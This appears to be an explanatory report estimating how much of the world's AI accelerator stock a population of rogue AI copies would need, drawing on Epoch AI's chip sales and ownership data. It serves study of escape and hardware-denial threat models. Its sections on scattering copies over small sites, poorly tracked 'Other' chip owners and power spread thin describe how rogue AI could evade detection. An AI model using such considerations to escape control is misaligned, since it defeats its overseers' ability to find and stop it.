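# How much of the world's AI chip stock a rogue AI population would need

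## What is being measured, and how a share is calculated

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developer and operators and outside their control. Discussions of the danger usually concern many instances running at once, because software is easy to copy. But each instance needs a computer, and a capable modern model needs a specialised, expensive one. Analysts can estimate the world's limited supply of these machines and then calculate what fraction of it a given number of rogue instances would use.

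The share of the world's AI chips that a rogue AI population needs affects whether anyone could deny it hardware. A million instances that needed a thousandth of all AI chips might fit into rented or stolen capacity that nobody watches closely, but if they needed half, the chips' owners would notice the loss. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that leading developers build tools to detect AI agents inside the company that egregiously misuse its computing power. How hard this is depends partly on how much computing power the agents need.

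### Chips, copies and tokens

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known kind, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are others. Developers use large numbers of these chips to conduct research and to train and run models, according to the database *AI Chip Users* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry.

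Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (a trillion of them in some current models) that determine what it produces. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A model's context length is the number of tokens it takes into account at once.

Here, a copy is one running instance of a model, working on its own task with its own context. Weights stored on a disk do not count as a copy, since they need no accelerator until someone runs them. Two instances working on different tasks count as two copies, even if they share the same chips and weights. The rogue population is all the copies of a rogue AI running at the same time.

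### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ greatly in computing power, so analysts convert chip counts to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers, which Epoch AI chose because developers now widely use 8-bit formats for inference and, at the major labs, for training. "Dense" means that the figure excludes the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

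Google's TPUv7, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about 1.5 of Amazon's weaker Trainium2 chips as one H100e. At that rate, the roughly 1.3 million Trainium2s it attributes to two campuses built for the AI company Anthropic equal about 870,000 H100e.

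The H100e unit is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ from them. It also leaves out memory, the omission that matters most for running copies. Nvidia's H200 is an H100 with more memory (141 gigabytes instead of 80, according to Epoch AI), but the extra memory doesn't raise its H100e count.

The installed stock is the total of all AI accelerators in the world at a given date, measured in H100e. Epoch AI bases its count on sales, but some of the chips sold may not be running yet, because installation in a data centre can take weeks or months after delivery, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. In a fast-growing market, this delay makes the number of chips sold noticeably larger than the number in operation, so a population that fills 1% of the chips sold fills somewhat more than 1% of those in operation.

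### The formula

The hosting share is the fraction of the installed stock that a rogue population would occupy:

**hosting share = (number of copies × H100e per copy) ÷ installed stock**

In an example with invented numbers, a rogue population has 200,000 copies, each copy needs half an H100e, and the world's installed stock is 10 million H100e. The copies need 200,000 × 0.5 = 100,000 H100e, so their hosting share is 100,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1%. If each copy needed five H100e instead, the share would be 10%.

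The real stock is larger and growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* already put it above 15 million H100e at the start of 2026. Because of this growth, the same population's share shrinks every month, and shares calculated against stocks from different dates can't be compared. Using a single dated figure, the reference stock, avoids this problem.

The number of copies comes from the scenario being examined. The H100e per copy is harder to determine because it depends on the model, the chip, the context length and how fast each copy must work. It can easily be less than one.

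### Memory, arithmetic and traffic

A model can run at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It has a trillion weights, which fill 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so running the model takes at least seven H100s, however little work it does. Eight H100s leave 140 gigabytes free. Copies running on the same chips share the weights, but each needs some of the free memory for its context, because the model stores intermediate results for every token in view (the "KV cache") to avoid computing them again. For Kimi K2.6, this cache takes about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens and grows in proportion to the context, reaching about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. The free memory on eight H100s would therefore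 hold some 500 copies with short contexts or about 30 with long ones, and slightly fewer in practice because the serving software also needs memory.

Processing each token also requires arithmetic and memory traffic. The arithmetic is about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight the model uses on that token, plus more operations as the context gets longer. The memory traffic comes from moving the weights from memory to the circuits that do the calculating. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens in parallel, so one pass over the weights serves thousands of tokens and arithmetic limits the speed. When it writes, it produces one token at a time and each token requires another pass, so memory traffic limits the speed. Epoch AI gives the example of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips that can move 576 terabytes a second. The rack takes just under a millisecond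 to make one pass over 500 gigabytes of weights, and 868 milliseconds to write a thousand tokens. If it is writing for a single copy, its arithmetic circuits are idle for nearly all of that time.

### Why one set of chips runs many copies

That idle time is the reason for batching, which means running many copies together on one set of weights. Once a weight has reached the arithmetic circuits, the chip can apply it to the next token of one copy or of several hundred with almost the same memory traffic, because only the copies' separate contexts add to it. In Epoch AI's idealised model of the GB200 rack, with 8,000 tokens of context per copy, the memory traffic for generating 1,000 tokens per copy takes about 868 milliseconds plus half a millisecond for each copy. With one copy, the rack therefore produces around 1,150 tokens a second. With 500 copies, the traffic takes about 1,118 milliseconds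 and the rack produces nearly 450,000 tokens a second in total, almost 400 times as many, although each copy runs about a fifth slower than it would alone.

The gain stops at around 870 copies per rack, where arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and each further copy slows all the others. With 25,000 tokens of context, this happens at only 130 copies. Real racks run well below these speeds, but measurements show the same pattern. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) quotes results that the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published in November 2026 for a newer Nvidia system, the Vera Rubin NVL72. The system produced 804 tokens a second when handling five requests at once (161 per request) and 48,929 when handling 1,536 (32 per request).

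The number of copies a set of chips can run depends on how fast each copy must run. The AA-AgentPerf test from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, sets a minimum speed of 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second per agent and then finds how many agents a system can sustain. The agents run coding tasks on a large Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with sequences that average about 27,000 tokens according to Nvidia. This comes close to a direct measurement of hardware per copy. Nvidia's own results were 57.5 agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per H200, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GB300 is 20 Times Faster Than Hopper*.

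The difference between those two chips shows a weakness in the H100e. A GB300 performs only about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so it counts as 2.5 H100e. Dividing that by the 57.5 copies it can host gives roughly 0.04 H100e per copy. An H200 counts as about one H100e but hosts far fewer copies, so each copy needs about 0.7 H100e. The same population would therefore have a hosting share about sixteen times larger on the older chips. The gap comes from memory and the links between chips, which the H100e leaves out. In *Inference Performance Index*, Li (2026) proposed a measure for Epoch AI that includes both. Nexithon Technologies report that, by that index, a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100.

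The newer chips also make up a growing part of the stock. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li (2026) compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit computing power. A hosting share in H100e is still worth calculating because counts of the world's chips use that unit. But the share can be wrong by a factor of ten if the H100e per copy is based on one generation of chip and the population runs on another.

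### Running copies and training a successor

The figures so far are for running a model that already exists. A rogue AI might also want to train a more capable successor, which takes far more hardware. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The GB200 rack from the earlier example, which can run hundreds of copies at once, has a peak speed of about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations a second. At that speed, it would need about 44 years to complete the run. Finishing in three months would take about 175 such racks, or more than 12,000 chips, even at peak speed, which no real training run sustains. The final run is also only part of the computing needed, because developers try out many ideas first. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarises media reports indicating that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to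 neither inference nor training runs.

During training, the chips repeatedly combine their results to update a single set of weights, so they need very fast links and developers normally put them on one site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that progress in AI relies on exponentially larger machines of this sort, and that the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Copies working on separate tasks don't need fast links to each other. The eight chips that hold one set of weights must be close together, but each group of eight can be in a different country. A population of copies could therefore spread over many small sites, none of them large enough to train a leading model. Light retraining of an existing model takes much less computing power and could be done at a site of that size, so using small sites would mainly prevent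 the population from training a successor from scratch.

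## How many AI chips exist and how fast the number grows

Companies that design AI chips rarely publish how many they sell, so any count of the world's stock is an estimate. The most complete public estimate comes from Epoch AI, which uses financial reports, analysts' forecasts and occasional remarks by chief executives. Its newest dated total is about 20 million H100e for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The stock has probably more than doubled since then.

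### From revenue to chips

The calculation differs between companies, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes each version. The Nvidia calculation matters most because Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power.

Nvidia reports its data-centre division's revenue from "compute" every quarter, which includes chips and servers but not networking equipment. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services and divides the rest among Nvidia's chip models, based mostly on executives' comments on earnings calls. It then divides each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips, and multiplies that number by the chip's H100e rating to get the computing power.

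In the three months to January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, the chip generation after the H100's. Epoch AI assumes that the B200, the main Blackwell chip then, sold for between $33,000 and $42,000. At $37,000 each, $11 billion pays for about 297,000 chips. Each counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, so they add about 750,000 H100e to the stock. The lowest price gives 840,000 H100e and the highest gives 660,000.

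The price is uncertain, and the split of revenue between chip models is partly guesswork. Epoch AI therefore uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results is its range. For one chip model in one quarter, the top of the range is typically about twice the bottom.

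Reported prices for the H100 ranged from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some included the server around the chip. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a better figure. He said Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation, Hopper, outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at that price. Huang is unlikely to have rounded 5 million down to 4 million, so Epoch AI uses somewhat higher prices, which fall from about $31,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

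Huang also disclosed sales of 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025. (His slide showed 6 million because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) For the same date, Epoch AI calculates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.5 million Blackwell chips. Its Blackwell number is about 15% lower than Huang's, and its Hopper number is a little higher. In H100e, Huang's figures come to about 11.6 million and Epoch AI's to 10.7 million, so Epoch AI's estimate for the largest part of the world's stock is about 8% below the seller's own figures.

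Google's TPUs have no market price, because Google kept those made up to 2025 for its own data centres. Google buys them from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into products and orders their manufacture. Broadcom's AI chip business brought in $20 billion in 2025, of which about $13 billion came from custom processors. Epoch AI assigns roughly $12 billion of that to Google and estimates the number of TPUs by dividing this sum by a price per chip, which it works out from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, and Google pays about $12,000 for it at a margin of around 60%.

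The estimated computing power of Google's TPUs depends heavily on the mix of models. In January 2026 Epoch AI changed its assumptions about how quickly Google moved from each TPU model to the next. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, this raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their cost by 3%, but their computing power by 36%.

Epoch AI estimates AMD's chips in much the same way as Nvidia's, starting from AMD's roughly $5 billion in AI chip revenue in 2024. It has no comparable revenue data for Huawei, so it combines outside estimates, which disagree. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Epoch AI gives more weight to SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100e for the year. A 50% error in that figure would change the world total by just over 1%.

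### Amazon's Trainium chips

Amazon designs Trainium chips for its own cloud and doesn't report quarterly revenue from them. Epoch AI's first estimate of their number started from the buildings that house them. The two Anthropic campuses, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi, hold a large part of all Trainium2s. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images and Amazon's statements that about 714,000 were online at New Carlisle and about 320,000 at Madison at the end of 2025.

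To extend the estimate from the two campuses to the whole fleet, Epoch AI also assumes that the campuses held 70% to 85% of the Trainium2s that Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2s. The midpoints of these ranges give a total of 1,034,000 ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.8 million chips. The full simulation gives 1.9 million, with a range from 1.3 to 2.7 million. Epoch AI's original estimate, published in January 2026 and also based on this kind of evidence, was 2.5 million.

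On 5 February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2s had "landed". Epoch AI adopted that number in March, which cut its estimate by 44%. The figure is uncertain because "landed" could mean delivered or running, and the statement seems to describe early February, not the end of December. These two problems bias the figure in opposite directions, and Epoch AI suggests an error of perhaps 10%. At 1.5 Trainium2s per H100e, 1.4 million chips equal about 930,000 H100e.

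Epoch AI assigns about 300,000 of the chips to 2024, 450,000 to the first half of 2025 and 650,000 to the second half. Amazon's older chips add between 200,000 and a million units, but each has only about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power. The count excludes Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, for lack of evidence.

Amazon's disclosure lowered the estimate by 1.1 million chips, or about 0.7 million H100e. That is less than 4% of the world total, so even a large error about a smaller vendor hardly changes the share of chips a rogue AI population would need. A comparable error about Nvidia would matter far more, but the evidence on Nvidia is much better.

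### The reference stock

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the database's first release, on 8 January 2026, put the total at more than 15 million H100e across Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. By the end of that month, Epoch AI's quarterly figures, with the higher TPU estimate, added up to about 18 million, although its data for Nvidia and Google still stopped around the start of November 2025. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 20 million H100e were sold by the end of 2025, over 10 million of them that year. This total also includes Cambricon, a Chinese company that sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, equivalent to fewer than 30,000 H100e.

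The following series adds up the January figures quarter by quarter, with a correction for Amazon's lower number. The last row comes from the rounded figure of 20 million.

| Date | Sold since the previous date (million H100e) | Total sold (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| End of 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| End of 2024 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| End of June 2025 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
| End of September 2025 | 3.7 | 16.0 |
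| End of 2025 | about 4 | about 20 |

Nvidia's chips made up about 4.7 million of the 6.7 million H100e sold by the end of 2024.

The reference stock is therefore all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, or 20 million H100e, and one percent is 200,000 H100e. This figure is almost a year old, but any total for late 2026 would be a projection from growth rates.

The 20 million figure could easily be off by 10% or 20%. If it were off by 25% in either direction, a calculated share of 1% would actually be between 0.8% and 1.3%. The uncertainty about how much hardware each copy needs matters more, because it can change the share by a factor of ten.

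### Chips sold and chips in operation

Epoch AI counts chips on delivery, so its total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 includes some that were not yet installed in a data centre and could not have run a rogue AI.

If chips start work one quarter after they are sold, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, the running chips were those sold by the end of June, about 12 million. A population that needs 200,000 H100e would occupy 1.25% of the working stock in the first case and 1.6% in the second, compared with 1% of the reference stock.

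Such a short delay matters this much because most of the stock is new. About two thirds of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was less than a year old, and a fifth was less than three months old. If sales were constant and chips lasted five years, a three-month delay would affect only about a twentieth of the stock.

The delay probably varies between sites. A company with a finished building can install racks within weeks, while one waiting for a grid connection may store them for months.

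### What the count leaves out

Consumer hardware seems the most relevant omission for a rogue AI, because millions of people own a gaming GPU and few of them watch it closely. Epoch AI doesn't count gaming GPUs, professional graphics cards or the chips in self-driving cars. These are a much smaller business for Nvidia than data centres, which have brought in close to 90% of its revenue in recent years. Gaming GPUs also suit large models badly. The weights of a model like Kimi K2.6 don't fit on any of them, and splitting the weights among many homes would mean sending data over slow internet connections for every token. Small models do run on gaming GPUs, so a population of copies of a small model could use some hardware beyond the reference stock.

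Some specialised AI chips are also missing from the count. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft makes an unknown number of Maia chips. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each about equal to an H100 on paper, but probably fell well short. Start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq sell chips that generate AI responses very quickly, so far in modest quantities. Epoch AI judges that these chips together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. If a rogue AI population needed 1% of the counted stock, adding 10% to the stock would lower that share to about 0.9%.

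The count also excludes chips that manufacturers have produced but not yet delivered. That is appropriate here, since these chips can't run anything until someone buys and installs them.

Smuggled Nvidia chips are already in the total, because the estimate starts from Nvidia's revenue, and the first buyer pays Nvidia wherever the chip ends up. Smuggling only makes it harder to say which country a chip is in and who controls it.

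However, Epoch AI never subtracts failed or retired chips, which raises its estimate. It thinks a typical AI chip lasts three to six years. Some chips sold in 2022 have probably failed or been retired already, but the database's chips from 2022 and 2023 total only 1.6 million H100e. Removing all of them would shrink the stock by 8%. Retirements will matter more if sales stop growing, because old chips will then make up a larger share of the total.

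### Power and data centres

The Decoder reported that the 15 million H100e in the first release needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. That figure seems to cover only the chips. All the chips in Epoch AI's January table have a combined rated power of just under 12 gigawatts, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity. The whole reference stock would therefore need about 25 gigawatts.

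By this measure, one H100e draws about 1.3 kilowatts. The figure for the New Carlisle campus is slightly higher. Epoch AI puts its computing capacity at the equivalent of 700,000 H100s and its power capacity at 1.1 gigawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100e. At these rates, a population that filled 1% of the reference stock would draw 250 to 320 megawatts. Nobody could hide that at a single site, but spread over hundreds of sites, it would add a few megawatts or less at each.

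Large data centres also offer a check on the chip count that doesn't start from revenue. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its site-by-site survey covered 44% of global AI computing power across 86 sites as of September 2026. The check is fairly weak because the 44% is a share of an estimated total, so it can't confirm that total. If the survey measured its sites correctly, the estimated total is at most about 2.3 times the true total (1 ÷ 0.44), but the survey can't show whether the estimate is too low. The Trainium episode shows that scaling up from a few well-observed sites can go badly wrong.

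A second way to check estimates of AI chip sales is to compare them with the supply of parts. Every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit, and few companies supply either. If the estimated sales would have used more memory than the industry produced, the estimates must be too high. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this kind of comparison among its purposes.

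Even the largest data centre contains only a small part of the stock. In June 2025, the largest was the New Carlisle campus, which had about 300,000 H100e according to Epoch AI, or 2.5% of all the computing power sold by then. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### How fast the stock grows

Two published growth rates measure different quantities over different periods. Epoch AI reported in early 2026 that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Later that year, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added by chip sales each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

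Both rates describe additions to the stock, not the total. Epoch AI got 3.3 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1) by fitting an exponential curve to the H100e sold in each quarter. The rates differ because they cover different years. After the release of ChatGPT, buyers rushed to get Nvidia's new H100, and additions grew about sixfold a year during 2023. That surge affects a curve that starts in 2022 but not one that starts in 2024. Annual sales in the series above follow the same pattern, growing fourfold from 2023 to 2024 and about 2.5-fold from 2024 to 2025.

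Growth of 2.5-fold a year is the better guide for the present and the near future. The total stock can temporarily grow faster or slower than sales. It tripled during 2025, from 6.7 to 20 million H100e, although sales rose only about 2.5-fold, because the starting stock was small compared with the new sales. If sales keep growing at that pace, the stock's growth will also settle at 2.5-fold a year.

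Growth may have slowed further within the period since 2024. Epoch AI finds some evidence of this but notes that it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. By the end of July 2026, Nvidia hadn't recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin. Measuring in H100e adds to the apparent slowdown, because the B300, which overtook the B200 in Nvidia's sales during 2025, has more memory but the same H100e rating. While buyers switched from the B200 to the B300, Nvidia's additions in H100e could rise only if it sold more chips.

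The total computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, reaching 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The number of chips rose by 65% to about 800,000, and a shift to more powerful models accounts for the rest of the increase. Broadcom shipped slightly more computing power that quarter than all the companies in the database together sold in the last quarter of 2024.

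If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, or about 26% a quarter, the total will reach roughly 49 million H100e by the end of 2026. Sales were 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, so they would be about 5.0, 6.3, 8.0 and 10.0 million in the four quarters of 2026. Applying the 2.6-fold annual growth in 8-bit computing power that Li found to the reference stock of 20 million gives a similar total of 52 million. Dividing a hosting share calculated against the reference stock by about 2.5 therefore gives the share of chips sold by the end of 2026.

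### What could slow the growth

Money is one limit on how fast the number of AI chips can grow. Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $200 billion in 2025, a quarter of the whole semiconductor industry's revenue of $800 billion. If Nvidia's data-centre sales grew 2.5-fold a year for two more years at constant prices, they would reach $1.25 trillion, well above the whole industry's 2025 revenue.

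Cheaper computing power would let the stock of AI chips grow faster for the same money, but Nvidia's prices for computing power have fallen slowly. At the prices Epoch AI uses, the computing power of one H100 (an H100e) cost $25,000 when bought as an H100, about $14,600 as a B200, and about $17,000 as a B300. The B300 has extra memory, which raises its price but not its H100e rating. Google pays a little over $5,000 per H100e for its TPUv7, so a shift towards custom chips would speed up the stock's growth without more spending.

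Manufacturing also limits growth, because advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory have both been bottlenecks and each new factory takes years to build. New data centres also need electricity. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100e, the 29 million H100e projected for 2026 would require nearly 40 gigawatts, one and a half times what the entire reference stock needs, or somewhat less because newer chips use less power per H100e. If data centre construction falls behind, chips will sit unused for longer after delivery, so growth in the working stock could slow before growth in sales does.

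A lack of buyers looks less likely in the short run. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Chip sellers also expect growth, though they have an interest in sounding confident. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, more than three times that of a year earlier, and it forecast $21.7 billion for the fourth, more than in all of 2025. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the AI business could double in the following year. That would still be fast, but well below Broadcom's current growth rate.

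### The shrinking share of a fixed population

Suppose that a rogue population needs 200,000 H100e and never grows. It starts with 1% of the stock at the end of 2025, and its share then depends on what happens to chip sales:

| Growth in quarterly sales | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (4 million H100e every quarter) | 1% | 0.56% | 0.38% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 1% | 0.41% | 0.16% |
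| 3.3-fold a year | 1% | 0.36% | 0.12% |

The world's AI chip stock has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a rogue population that starts with 1% of the stock and adds no hardware would lose more than four fifths of its share in two years. To keep its 1%, it would have to double its hardware about every nine months.

The population's share of the stock also falls a lot if sales stay flat, because 16 million H100e a year is a large addition to a stock of 20 million. A slump in chip sales would slow the fall but not reverse it. The share would rise only if owners scrapped chips faster than they bought new ones, or if the population grew.

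## Who owns the chips and who uses them

The company that owns an AI chip is often not the one that uses it, and both may be based outside the country where the chip is located. At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the Trainium chips on which Anthropic trains and runs its models. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, rents chips from the American company Oracle, reportedly in data centres outside China. Those chips are American if counted by owner but Chinese if counted by user.

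Who owns the chips, who uses them and which country they are in all matter for denying hardware to a rogue AI. The owner can switch the machines off, the user is the most likely to notice missing capacity, and the country's government can order either of them to act.

### How Epoch AI assigns chips to buyers

Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners database has the most detailed public figures on ownership. It divides the chips in the sales estimate among their buyers. Epoch AI uses "owner" informally to mean the company that controls the chips, even if outside investors hold part of the data centre or the chips are collateral for a loan. Chips that an AI lab rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's.

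Chips that companies design for themselves are easy to assign to an owner. Epoch AI assigns TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon, although both companies rent them out. It assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group, because customers who can legally buy Nvidia's better chips have little reason to choose Huawei's.

Nvidia's final customers are harder to identify because Nvidia often sells to server makers, which resell the chips, and it doesn't publish how much each final customer buys. Epoch AI combines Nvidia's remarks to investors with analysts' estimates. Through most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Adding Meta brings the share to about 60%.

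The research firm Omdia estimated in late 2024 that Microsoft had bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips that year, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI averaged these numbers with figures from Bloomberg and estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each.

Epoch AI had no such figures from analysts for most of 2025, so it adjusted the older ones. It raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13%, because otherwise Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in a year when Meta was rushing to build AI data centres. It also raised Amazon and Google to about 9% each, put Oracle at 7% to 8%, and left Microsoft at 21%.

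A company's share of revenue differs slightly from its share of chips, because hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less per server than smaller clouds. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, they get (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times the average number of chips per dollar. With half the market and a 10% discount, that is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the revenue shares.

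Oracle's share is the least certain, but one large site provides a rough check. If Oracle accounted for 7% to 8% of Nvidia's sales, it would have bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first nine months of 2025. Its largest project, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, had about 250,000 H100e by September. That is about half of Oracle's estimated purchases, which seems plausible for its largest project. The ratio would still seem plausible if Oracle's true share were a third higher or lower.

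### The five hyperscalers

Epoch AI has published two different figures for the share of the world's AI computing power that hyperscalers together own. Its chart of ownership over time shows 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. One of its newsletter posts gives about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%.

A counting error probably explains the difference between the 68% and 71% figures. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its database because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by around 1 million H100e. An error of that size fits the two figures, since 71% of 20 million is 14.2 million, which is about 68% of 21 million. The 71% figure is therefore better.

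Google owns the most AI compute, around 5 million H100e or 25% of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). About three quarters of that is TPUs, as Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* notes, while the other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia chips. Meta owns about 2.3 million H100e, a fifth of it in AMD chips.

Subtracting Google's and Meta's chips from the 14.2 million leaves about 6.9 million H100e for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. Microsoft's 21% share of those sales is about 2.7 million, and Amazon's 9% share is about 1.2 million. Amazon also has 0.9 million H100e in Trainium2 chips. Oracle has about 1 million, an estimate based on the size of the counting error. The total is 5.8 million, about 1 million less than the 6.9 million above, partly because it leaves out AMD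 chips, Amazon's older chips and the hyperscalers' discount.

The hyperscalers' share may have stopped rising. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia reported that its five largest customers accounted for just over 50% of its data-centre revenue and that other customers led the growth. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the five companies' combined share of Nvidia's sales for that quarter to 53%.

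### Chinese companies

Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, or about 1.1 million H100e, according to the same Epoch AI announcement. That is less than any of the four largest hyperscalers owns, and the share has fallen over time. The figure covers private and state-owned companies based in mainland China and includes only chips bought through official channels.

Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022 total about 400,000 H100e. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power, at least on paper, because the United States tightened its restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

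H100e is a poor guide to how many copies an H20 can run. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because each performs about 15% as much arithmetic as an H200. But the H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models. If each H20 can do as much inference as an H100, these chips have the inference capacity of 1.5 million H100s, almost seven times their H100e count.

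Smuggled chips could raise China's share considerably. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Counting these chips under China instead of "Other" would give China between 7% and 13% of the reference stock.

### CoreWeave and the other smaller clouds

CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller clouds, publishes enough about its data centres to allow a fairly precise estimate of how many chips it has. It had 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 and 250,000 a year later, when its power capacity was 360 megawatts. For 2025 it published only its power capacity, which rose to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips added that year from the extra 490 megawatts, assuming that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China.

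CoreWeave had an estimated 497,000 GPUs in operation at the end of 2025, equal to 781,000 H100e. It probably had another 70,000 H100e waiting for data-centre space, for a total of about 850,000. At typical rental prices, the operating fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported.

CoreWeave also installed chips faster as 2025 went on. The time before chips started earning money fell from about three months early in the year to only weeks by the end, if the building was ready.

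CoreWeave is much larger than the other smaller clouds, which include Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and Crusoe. It has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds for computing power, those 15 own less than 850,000 H100e in total.

It is unclear who owns most of the "Other" category, the roughly 3.3 million H100e (17% of the reference stock) left after counting the hyperscalers, Chinese companies, CoreWeave and xAI. Nearly all of these are Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI thinks smaller clouds may own most of them. But if the 15 largest Western clouds after CoreWeave own less than 0.85 million H100e, others own at least 2.4 million. Possible owners include dozens of still smaller clouds, clouds in Asia and the Middle East, research organisations, and companies that buy chips for their own use. Tesla, for example, reported 120,000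 H100e for training in September 2025. Some of the smuggled chips are also in this group, since they seem to have passed mainly through server makers and small Asian clouds.

These 2.4 million H100e are 12% of the reference stock. Nobody has published a full list of their owners, and a rogue AI could probably hide more easily on these chips than in the hyperscalers' data centres.

### Governments

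Epoch AI's ownership database has no category for governments. It places research institutions such as the US national laboratories in "Other". Governments outside China therefore own at most 17% of the reference stock, and probably far less, because companies own much of "Other".

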